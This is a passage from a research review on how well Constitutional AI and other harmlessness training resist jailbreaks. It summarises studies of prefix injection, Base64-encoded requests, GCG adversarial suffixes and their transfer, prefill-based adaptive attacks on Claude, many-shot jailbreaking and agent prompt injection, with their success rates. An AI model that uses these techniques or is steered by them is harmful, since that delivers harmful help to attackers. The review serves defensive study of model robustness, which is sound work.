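# Measured limits of Constitutional AI training as a defense against jailbreaks

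## What is Constitutional AI training, and what did its first tests measure?

Constitutional AI (CAI) is a method for training a language model to avoid harmful answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in December 2022. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles, and an AI then compares pairs of answers according to similar principles. People write the principles but don't have to label individual answers as harmful or harmless. CAI is a form of harmlessness training, which is any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) meant to make a model decline harmful requests.

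A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful help from a model that refuses the same request when asked directly. Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Red teamers may use jailbreaks, but a lot of red teaming is ordinary conversation in which a person keeps pressing the model to misbehave.

Researchers usually summarize an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it gets the model to comply. That rate depends on the person or program judging what counts as complying. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common judges on the same 1,040 answers, which two open models had given under the same automated attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, though only the finding that the second was more vulnerable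 survived a statistical correction, and a human reader saw little difference between them. The judges' results differed partly because one flagged refusals for mentioning bombs. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge, and a gap of a few points between two studies may not reflect a real difference.

### The two stages of training

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a helpful-only model, which will help with nearly anything because it has been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless.

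In the first, supervised stage, the model learns by imitating example answers. To create an example, the researchers give the helpful-only model a prompt that invites harm. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app. The researchers then give the model a written instruction to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They next instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The researchers pair the original question with the rewritten answer to make a training example, leaving out the first answer and the critique.

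Each matching set of critique and revision instructions counts as one principle. The team wrote 16 principles, many quite similar, and drew one at random for each of the four rounds of revision per prompt. They had 42,496 red-team prompts from human writers and generated another 140,335 with a language model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model (one that had only learned to predict text) on the whole collection, which also included answers to 135,296 ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

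The second stage is reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward answers that score well. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a separate network, the preference model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores. CAI keeps this machinery but takes the people out of the harmlessness comparisons. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a red-team prompt. A feedback model then sees them as options A and B of a multiple-choice question, together with a principle from a second set of 16. One such principle asks for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If the feedback model assigns the probabilities p(A) and p(B) to the two options, the training label for A is

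p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

The preference model learns a weak preference from a label of 0.55 and a strong one from a label of 0.95. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. They also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, but this pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the team clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

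The preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI-made harmlessness comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. CAI therefore still used human feedback, but only for helpfulness.

### The 2022 tests

The main comparison was among models with 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It included the CAI models, an RLHF model trained only for helpfulness, and an RLHF model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

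In the first test, crowdworkers held conversations in which they chose between two models' answers at each step. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, a chess rating in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. On the conventional scale, a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. The harmlessness scores are based on 8,135 comparisons and the helpfulness scores on 10,274. Together, these comparisons covered 24 saved versions of the models.

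The CAI models trained with both stages were the most harmless, ahead of the helpful-only model and the RLHF model trained with human harm labels. CAI models trained with only the first stage were more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the RLHF model. Having the feedback model write out its reasoning made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

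The second test scored harmfulness on an absolute scale. In earlier experiments, crowdworkers had tried to get a model to say something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict that rating from a conversation, then used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. The helpful-only model grew more harmful during training, while the other RLHF model and both CAI models grew less harmful. The researchers cautioned that the scores might be poorly calibrated, since workers differ in how they grade. The large number of answers per prompt gives a very good idea of how a model behaves on those 64 prompts, but no idea of how it behaves on an unusual prompt outside the set.

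These are decent tests of whether AI labels can replace human labels, but poor tests of resistance to jailbreaks. The test conversations were, in the authors' words, "similar in distribution" to the training data, while jailbreaks typically work by putting a request in a form the training did not cover. Elo scores are also purely relative, so they can't be converted into attack success rates. A model that helped with 45 percent of harmful requests would still rank first if every other model in the pool helped with half.

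The instructions to the raters cause a subtler problem. When two answers were equally harmless, raters were to prefer one that engaged with the user and explained its objection over one that dodged the request. The RLHF model had learned from older comparisons that rewarded dodging, and the authors suspect that the new instruction lowered its harmlessness score. But a canned refusal is completely harmless, and it is a good outcome against a jailbreak. Some of CAI's lead in harmlessness may therefore reflect the raters' preference for engagement rather than less harmful answers.

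Crowdworkers typed whatever attacks occurred to them. No one ran an optimized attack, in which a program or a patient expert searches for an input that works. The results are averages over the crowdworkers' attempts, but a real attacker can discard failed attempts and use the one that succeeds.

The authors listed robustness as a "remaining issue" and asked whether models could become "essentially immune to red-team attacks". They reasoned that a model that explains its refusals stays useful even under heavy harmlessness training, so developers could scale up automated red teaming and train on what it finds. They hoped this later training would make models robust. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a policy memo from April 2023, leaves out the later training and says that CAI itself "could increase resistance to red-teaming attacks" because it eases the conflict between being useful and being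 safe. The memo offers no measurement of resistance and warns that CAI does not replace robust testing before deployment.

### What Anthropic already knew about red teaming

A few months before it introduced CAI, Anthropic measured something closer to resistance, on models trained without CAI. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested four types of model at each size: a plain language model, one prompted with many examples of good conduct, an RLHF model, and one with "rejection sampling", which generated sixteen answers and showed only the two that a preference model rated least harmful.

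The usually cited result, that RLHF models became harder to red team as they grew while the other kinds showed a flat trend, depends on the measure. The trend appears in harmlessness scores from the same preference model that RLHF had trained these models to score well with. The attackers' own ratings of their success show no clear trend with size. Those ratings are noisy. When other reviewers graded a sample of the same attacks, agreement reached only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the ratings are independent of the training, which seems a good reason to treat the scaling result with some care. Anthropic's memo for policymakers, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, gives only the encouraging trend.

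By either measure, rejection sampling was hard to defeat, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was largely because it was evasive. They also report that Anthropic staff could get the RLHF model to produce harmful text by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the released dataset contains no such roleplay attacks. CAI's human-written training prompts came from the same line of work, so CAI may well have the same gap.

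### Why a score for Claude is not a score for CAI

Most of the later evidence about jailbreaks concerns commercial versions of Claude, which combine CAI with human feedback, other training and sometimes separate filters on inputs and outputs. The principles used for Claude also differ from those in the research paper, according to a footnote in Anthropic's 2023 memo, and the company published a new constitution in 2026.

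An attack's success rate against a version of Claude measures the whole product, so neither a good nor a bad result can be attributed to CAI. If an attack succeeds on 20 percent of requests, for example, CAI might have stopped most of the other 80 percent or hardly any of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's study of its filters, measured training and filtering separately, but it did not separate CAI from the rest of the harmlessness training. Isolating CAI's effect requires running the same attack on two copies of the same model, one trained with CAI and one without. Outside researchers have tried this on small open models.

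### Replications on open models

In the closest copy of the original procedure, *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) put Meta's Llama 3-8B through both stages with 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 comparisons. The two changes were using GPT-4o as the feedback model and using direct preference optimization (DPO) in the second stage. DPO learns from pairs of answers without a separate preference model. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) applies a similar recipe to Mistral 7B and includes a test of only ten red-team prompts, asked first on their own and then preceded by a well-known hand-written jailbreak.

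Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, used a variant of CAI to train a Llama model whose refusals had already been removed. They broke the principles into 167 specific questions and rewarded the model for answers that passed them. Their attacks included human-written jailbreaks and others evolved by a program called AutoDAN, all prepared against a sibling of the tested model. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, applied only CAI's first stage to a helpful-only Mistral 7B, using four constitutions based on different ethical outlooks.

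| Study | Kind of request | Harmful answers without CAI | Harmful answers with CAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Red-team question set | 71% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | Direct | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hugging Face | Hand-made jailbreak | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Dineen and colleagues | Direct | 80% | 60% |
| Dineen and colleagues | Jailbreaks written by people | 77% | 50% |
| Dineen and colleagues | AutoDAN | 93% | 53% |
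| Del Pinal and colleagues | Direct | Over 90% | About 56 points lower in the weakest version |

CAI reduced harmful output in every test, usually by a lot, but a great deal remained. The Hugging Face result is the most suggestive, even though it rests on ten prompts, too few to support a percentage, which came from the same collection as the training data. The model gave no harmful answers when asked directly, but a familiar jailbreak worked half the time. Most of the other figures measure willingness to refuse more than resistance to jailbreaks, because a model that still answers 60 percent of undisguised harmful requests can often be misused without one.

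It is also unclear whether the constitution was responsible for the model's resistance to jailbreaks. Dineen and colleagues compared their model with one trained by DPO, without a constitution, to prefer the answers of an ordinary safety-trained Llama. After equal numbers of training steps, attacks succeeded on average 52 percent of the time against the constitutional model and 67 percent against the DPO model. With eight times as many steps, the DPO model's rate fell to 43 percent.

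Zhang also measured a 9.8 percent drop in helpfulness, and the trained model sometimes repeated polite closing lines, which Zhang traced to strings of emojis in the revised answers. Small models may be bad at criticizing their own answers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested the critique-and-revise step without training on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after suppressing their refusals. The two Llama-based models were good at removing harm from their answers. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques included suggestions for improving the harmful answer. These replications could therefore understate CAI's effect on a model of Claude's size, though they don't show by how much.

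The best control comes from an experiment that departs further from the 2022 method. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had a Claude model write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Claude's 2026 constitution, and then a matching set based on a handbook about careful work that says nothing about values. They trained small add-on modules for open models on each set, without any jailbreak examples. The constitution modules made the models harder to jailbreak, and the handbook modules made them easier. Against attacks that escalate over several turns, the constitution module improved the defense of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the effect of the handbook module raised the gain to about 30 points, but also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. The two sets of texts differed little except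 in their source document, so the values in the constitution do seem to matter. But the modules learned from finished texts, with no reinforcement learning from AI comparisons, so the result supports the usefulness of a constitution's content and only loosely that of the 2022 training procedure.

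## Do attacks made for other models work on Claude, and what changes when they are adapted to it?

The experiments on open models varied the training, but outside researchers can't retrain Claude, so they have varied the attack instead. Their results differ widely. Claude 2 resisted one automated attack on almost 98% of requests in 2023, but another team later jailbroke the model on all 50 requests they tried.

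### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives. A chatbot learns to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Suppose a reader asks a library chatbot, trained never to reveal how a novel ends, to start its answer with "Of course, here is how it ends". The instruction looks innocent, so the chatbot follows it. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows those words, so the chatbot's training in text prediction now favors revealing the ending. Wei and colleagues call this technique prefix injection. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%.

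The other reason is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers much less ground than the text a model learns from beforehand, so the model has skills in areas where it never learned to refuse. For example, the reader could ask about the novel in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models pick up Base64 from the internet, but their safety training probably contains few requests written in it, so the chatbot can read the question without treating it as one to refuse.

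Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on Claude v1.3 and GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. They read every answer themselves and counted an attack as successful if the answer addressed the request, regardless of how accurate or useful the answer was.

| Attack | Success on Claude v1.3 | Success on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 3% |
| Best popular roleplay prompt | 9% | 75% |
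| Prefix injection | 0% | 22% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 38% | 34% |
| Request with its sensitive phrases split up | 59% | 34% |
| Best combination of techniques | 84% | 94% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Claude was much better than GPT-4 at refusing roleplay attacks. Only one of four popular roleplay prompts worked on Claude, and it succeeded on 3 of the 32 requests. Anthropic's staff had found a weakness to roleplay attacks in an earlier model, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that the company trained Claude against them. But Claude also refused a harmless control question inside the same prompts, so it had apparently learned to recognize the roleplay format at least as much as the harmful content.

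That training gave little protection against requests in other unusual forms. This is consistent with the 2022 version of CAI, which used ordinary red-team prompts, but Claude's other training could equally be responsible. The strongest attacks also worked beyond the original 32 requests. On 317 new requests that both models had refused when asked directly, two combination attacks succeeded against Claude 87% and 89% of the time, and at least one of the two worked on 99% of the requests.

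### Would larger models fix this?

Wei and colleagues argue that scaling alone would not prevent jailbreaks, because competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT lost reward when it drifted too far from the original model's text predictions, so even its safety training had to balance safety against prediction.

Scaling could make mismatched generalization worse, because a more capable model can understand requests disguised in more ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand requests in Base64 and complied with 3% of them, while GPT-4 understood them better and complied with 34%. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64, for example, will miss harmful requests written in it.

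I trust the reasoning more than this comparison. The two OpenAI models differed in training as well as capability, and the result reverses for roleplay, where the best popular prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4. Greater capability seems to have changed which attacks worked, without making the model more vulnerable to all of them.

Under this argument, developers could still extend safety training along with capabilities by adding codes, foreign languages and odd formats to the training data. But the combinations are difficult to cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model can resist one at a time may defeat it together. Ten techniques can form 1,023 combinations, even ignoring the order in which an attacker applies them.

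### How a program can search for a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues mostly built their attacks by hand. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for attacks. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request. The suffix is a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) that often looks like nonsense to a person.

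The program looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, which is also the aim of prefix injection. If x is the request with its suffix and y is the agreeable opening, the program tries to minimize

L(x) = −log p(y | x).

A lower L means the model is more likely to open with y. Once it does, it tends to continue with the harmful answer.

A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^90 possible forms, too many to try. GCG therefore uses the model's gradient to estimate how replacing the token at each position would change L. It runs a sample of the most promising replacements through the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the effect of these suffixes to information flowing from them into the last formatting tokens before the answer.

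Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private. Zou and colleagues therefore made their suffixes on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco. They optimized each suffix on 25 requests at once so that it would work on many others, then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. An attack built on one model and used on another is called a transfer attack.

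| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% |
| With a suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Best of several suffixes for each request | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

The 2.1% for Claude 2 amounts to about 8 requests out of 388.

### Was Claude 2 robust?

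Something about Claude 2 made these particular suffixes ineffective, and its training may well have helped. The same suffixes worked on Claude Instant 1, another Anthropic model, for nearly half the requests.

Zou and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between models. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. In image recognition, attacks built on a copy of a model usually transfer to that model better than attacks built on an unrelated one. This could explain the very high success rate on GPT-3.5, but not the gap between the two Claude models.

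The choice of source models clearly mattered for Claude Instant 1, whose failure rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when the researchers added Guanaco to the optimization. With Vicuna alone, both Claude models would have looked almost immune. The higher figure comes from a single suffix, so some of the increase may be luck. Either way, a low transfer rate can change drastically with another suffix.

A filter is a less likely explanation. Claude's chat website appeared to screen messages before they reached the model, but its API, which lets software use the model, did not. The researchers set Claude's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Developers normally do this through the API, so the filter probably had little effect on the 2.1%.

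Zou and colleagues also got Claude 2 to produce harmful text with some manual help. They first engaged it in a word game that substituted other terms for key words in the request, and then used the suffix. They report this as an anecdote, without a success rate, but it shows that a fairly simple addition could make a failed attack work.

The best test would be to make suffixes on a copy of Claude. A later version of the paper approximated this by making them on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers. These suffixes transferred better than those from the other sources, but the researchers averaged the results over several commercial models, so the effect on Claude itself is unclear.

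*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that an attack transfers better when it is strong on its source model and when the source and target models represent text similarly. Training the source model on the target's answers improved transfer, even when those answers were only to harmless prompts. An attacker could therefore build a better stand-in for a commercial model without first getting any harmful answers from it.

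Angell and colleagues take this as evidence of a flaw in how models represent text that is deeper than the failure of safety training to generalize. I think both explanations could be true, because models that represent text similarly might also have similar gaps in their safety training.

### Why a low transfer rate is weak evidence

GCG often transfers badly even to models that are easy to jailbreak. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated GCG suffixes on Llama-3-8B and tried them on seven other models, none of them Claude. The average success rate was 18.4%, and the rate on Vicuna, which has weak defenses, was 17.8%.

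Yang and colleagues attributed the attack's weakness to the goal of its search. Standard GCG pushes a model toward an exact opening sentence, which may not be how that model would begin a harmful answer. It also penalizes trivial differences in wording or formatting near the end of that sentence. The team instead told the model in the prompt how to begin, and scored only the first few tokens. The average success rate rose to 50.3%, and the rate on Vicuna rose to 88.2%. Vicuna itself had not changed, so it had resisted the original attack because that attack was weak.

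How well an attack transfers may also depend on the source model's own defenses. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared suffixes from Llama 3.2 with suffixes from Qwen, which was easier to jailbreak. Llama's suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. If that holds more widely, a weakly defended model like Vicuna was a poor choice for developing attacks on Claude 2.

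### Attacks adapted to Claude

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular model or defense it targets. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) built such attacks for a range of models, including six versions of Claude. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the top score of 10.

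Their basic attack combined a fixed set of written instructions with a suffix. To find the suffix, a program made random changes to it and kept those that made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. This search needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients. OpenAI revealed some of these probabilities and Anthropic did not, so the researchers needed another approach for Claude.

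The researchers first tried a transfer attack, reusing a suffix developed against GPT-4. They adapted it to Claude by moving part of the instructions into the system prompt, where a developer normally sets rules for the model. They also tried each request several times.

Their other approach used prefilling, a feature of Claude's API that let a developer write the start of Claude's answer and have the model continue from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for tasks such as skipping preambles and enforcing a format. Andriushchenko and colleagues used it to write an agreeable opening to a harmful answer. In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model for that opening, and GCG searches for a string that produces it, whereas prefilling let the attacker write it directly.

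| Model | Best earlier attack | Suffix from GPT-4 | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 68% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | None | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 96% | 100% |

Claude 2.0 resisted the 2023 suffixes, but a suffix with better instructions around it and several attempts succeeded. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus would have looked secure if the researchers had tried only the suffix from GPT-4, but prefilling jailbroke both.

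The table can't show exactly how much the new attacks improved on the old ones, because the earlier figures come from different sets of requests and sometimes different judges. Even where the rate is 100%, an answer that gets the judge's top score may be of no use to a criminal.

Repeated attempts matter as well. If an attack has probability p of working on each independent attempt, its chance of working at least once in n attempts is

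1 − (1 − p)^n.

The researchers needed no more than 10 attempts per request for Claude 2.0, but allowed up to 100 for Claude 2.1. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so Claude 2.1 may have refused most individual attempts. That may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying, but it would help a company that can detect and block repeated attempts.

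When the researchers checked the answers by hand, they found that around 20% of the positive verdicts from GPT-4, the judge, were wrong for Claude 2.1, compared with less than 5% for the other models. Every extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. The real success rate may have been closer to 80%, which would still be very high for the most resistant Claude model in the study.

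Like Claude v1.3, which resisted roleplay, two models from other developers resisted one kind of attack but were vulnerable to another. GCG succeeded only 6% of the time against R2D2, an open model trained specifically to resist it. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead used a prompt containing an example of an unsafe answer, which worked on 90% of requests, and random search raised this to 100%. The standard suffixes that Yang and colleagues transferred to Google's Gemma-7B succeeded 0.3% of the time, but Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% by optimizing directly against the model.

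### Do these attacks still work?

The prefilling attack should no longer work in its published form on newer Claude models. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from a maker of software for AI agents, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling. This removes an easy attack, but it is a change to the interface and doesn't show whether the training has improved. It also wouldn't have stopped the suffix from GPT-4, which worked on 96% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet without prefilling.

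Newer transfer studies often leave Claude out, and those that include it are hard to compare with the older results. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested two jailbreaks in ten languages and found GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant models. However, one of the jailbreaks raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers in English from 4% to 61%, so a model could be among the most resistant in this test and still fail often. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, the attack that transferred best gets the model to start with an agreeable word, and it had an average success rate of about 43%.

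Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested a different kind of misuse, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't request. GCG strings made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. But the attack was fairly weak even on Qwen3-4B, one of those small models, where its success rate was only 24.1%.

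In the same study, Hofer and colleagues used TAP, a method in which one language model writes an attack and revises it after seeing the target's response. TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B but only about 5% of the time on GPT-5, even though it could query GPT-5 directly. Attacking a newer model directly therefore doesn't guarantee a high success rate, at least with this method. This result may not carry over to Claude, because the study's main targets were GPT-5 and two small open models.

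## Does more harmlessness training stop many-shot jailbreaking?

Bai and colleagues hoped in 2022 that training models on a large scale to refuse known attacks would make them almost immune to red teaming. Anthropic later tried this kind of training against many-shot jailbreaking. It forced attackers to write longer prompts but did not stop the attack.

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long series of invented exchanges, called shots, in which a user asks for harmful help and an assistant gives it, then adds the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. It does this through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Ordinary users rely on the same ability when, for example, they paste in fifty customer reviews labeled as complaints or praise and expect the model to label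 the next one.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, had a helpful-only model write hundreds of exchanges, shuffled them, and sent them to Claude 2.0 as a single message. Some of the final requests were for help with things like weapons or disinformation. Others were yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, or harmless questions asked after examples in which the assistant answered with insults. The attack never worked with five example exchanges but worked consistently with 256. For the requests for harmful help, the success rate had not leveled off with prompts of almost 70,000 tokens.

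Other companies' models had the same weakness. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to make GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 all adopt the harmful answers. Some members of the team also repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. It succeeded more often than any other attack in that benchmark.

An attacker doesn't need examples of the exact help they want, but the examples must be varied. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception after showing only examples about discrimination, the attack failed. When they drew examples from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as it did with examples of deception.

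### How success grows with the number of examples

The effect of adding examples follows a simple formula:

expected −log P(harmful answer) = C n^(−α) + K.

P is the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer, and n is the number of shots. The left side is an average over many requests, and it falls as the attack gets stronger. C sets how high the curve starts, so a model with a larger C is harder to jailbreak with few examples. The exponent α sets how quickly extra examples reduce that resistance. K is the floor that the curve approaches as the prompt gets longer. When K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and researchers call α the slope and the height set by C the intercept.

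Suppose, as an invented example, that K = 0 and α = 0.5, and that an attack counts as working once the value falls to 1, a probability of about 37%. If C = 20, the attacker needs 400 shots, because 20/√400 = 1. If training doubles C to 40, the attacker needs four times as many shots, 1,600, but the attack then works as well as before. Halving α to 0.25 while leaving C at 20 would help far more, raising the number of shots needed to 160,000. Raising K above 1 would stop the attack at any length.

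The formula describes a trend, not a success rate. Anil and colleagues measured the probability of specific written answers, and any particular long answer is improbable, even from a model that is certain to comply in some form. The measure is still useful because it shows an attack getting stronger while its success rate is close to zero.

Harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions follow the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack draws on ordinary in-context learning. If so, the weakness may be hard to remove without damaging a useful ability. This would also explain a worrying result in the Claude 2.0 family, where larger models had larger exponents and so picked up the harmful pattern from fewer examples.

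There is also some evidence from models' internal representations. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how two small open models represented one fixed harmful request as the number of harmful examples before it rose from 1 to 16. The representation moved steadily from the region of harmful requests to the region of harmless ones. Prompt length itself may also contribute, since *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that long prompts can break a model's safety training even when the examples in them are harmless.

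### What training changed

Anil and colleagues first measured how the formula's parameters changed during ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning. C rose, so direct requests and short attacks became less likely to work, but the exponent did not fall.

The researchers then trained models on many-shot attacks. In the supervised version, the model learned from harmless answers to attacks of up to 10 shots and was tested on attacks of up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, many-shot attacks replaced the usual harmlessness prompts for a smaller Claude 2.0 model, and a preference model penalized harmful answers. Both times, C rose again and the exponent barely changed. After enough supervised training, examples of bad behavior still had their full effect, but examples of good behavior no longer made good answers more likely, presumably because the model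 already gave them by default.

These experiments tested harmlessness training in general and did not isolate the effect of CAI. They are still a fairly direct test of the 2022 hope, because the developers knew about the attack and trained specifically against it.

Researchers at Stanford reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as weighing two guesses about the kind of text it is reading. In a simplified version, the model starts with odds o that this is a text in which the assistant helps with harm, and each example multiplies those odds by r. After n examples the odds are

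o × r^n.

Training could lower the starting odds (o), the speed of learning from examples (r), or both. Meta's safety training of Llama 3.1 8B lowered only the starting odds. In small models built from scratch, a lot of further training eventually suppressed the unwanted pattern, but larger models needed more of it.

The delay looks even smaller under the Bayesian formula. If each example doubles the odds of harmful behavior, an attacker needs only about 10 more examples to offset training that makes the behavior a thousand times less likely at the start. The two formulas fit existing data about equally well, so it is hard to say how many more examples an attacker would need after a given amount of training.

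### Can better training flatten the curve?

The main evidence against this pessimism comes from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), by Ackerman and Panickssery, who was also an author of the Anthropic study. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which mixed normal conversations with many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used the model's real markers for user and assistant turns, and the other half used made-up labels, as an attacker would have to if the company stripped the real markers from users' messages.

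The table gives the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate. The attacks had 48 shots, except in the last row, where only 28 fit.

| Final request | Original model | Original model, made-up labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question, with insults in the examples | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| Harmful question from the training source | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful question from a second source | 29% | 0% | 1% |
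| Harmful question from a third source | 21% | 0% | 4% |

The training flattened the slope as well, and eliminated it in several tests. It did little damage to the model's usefulness. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned an unrelated number puzzle from examples just as well. In long ordinary conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's answers by more than two to one.

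Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the generalization to training on attacks with made-up labels, because the training didn't generalize without them. The relative length of the training and test attacks, which also differed from the Anthropic experiment, may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 shots and tested on attacks three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens and trained on attacks at least as long as any in their tests. They therefore showed that the training generalizes to new questions, but didn't test whether it generalizes to longer attacks.

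Their own results give some reason for doubt. On harmful questions from the training source, the slope became shallower but not flat. They estimate that the trained model would begin to fail at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the limit they worked within, but modern models, including this one, can read prompts that long. Developers could respond by training on longer attacks, and nobody has shown that this would fail.

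The success of the made-up labels alone may not carry over to stronger models either. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels in attacks on Claude, the slope stayed about the same and the attack seemed to become more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble reading the unfamiliar labels.

### A theorem about long prompts

There is also a theoretical argument that training can only delay such attacks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, assume that a model's output is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and that the bad part has weight w before anyone enters a prompt. They also assume that the two parts stay distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence from the bad part provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, about which part wrote it,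 however much text came before.

Sentences are scored from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good. Suppose that the bad part's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The theorem then says that for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

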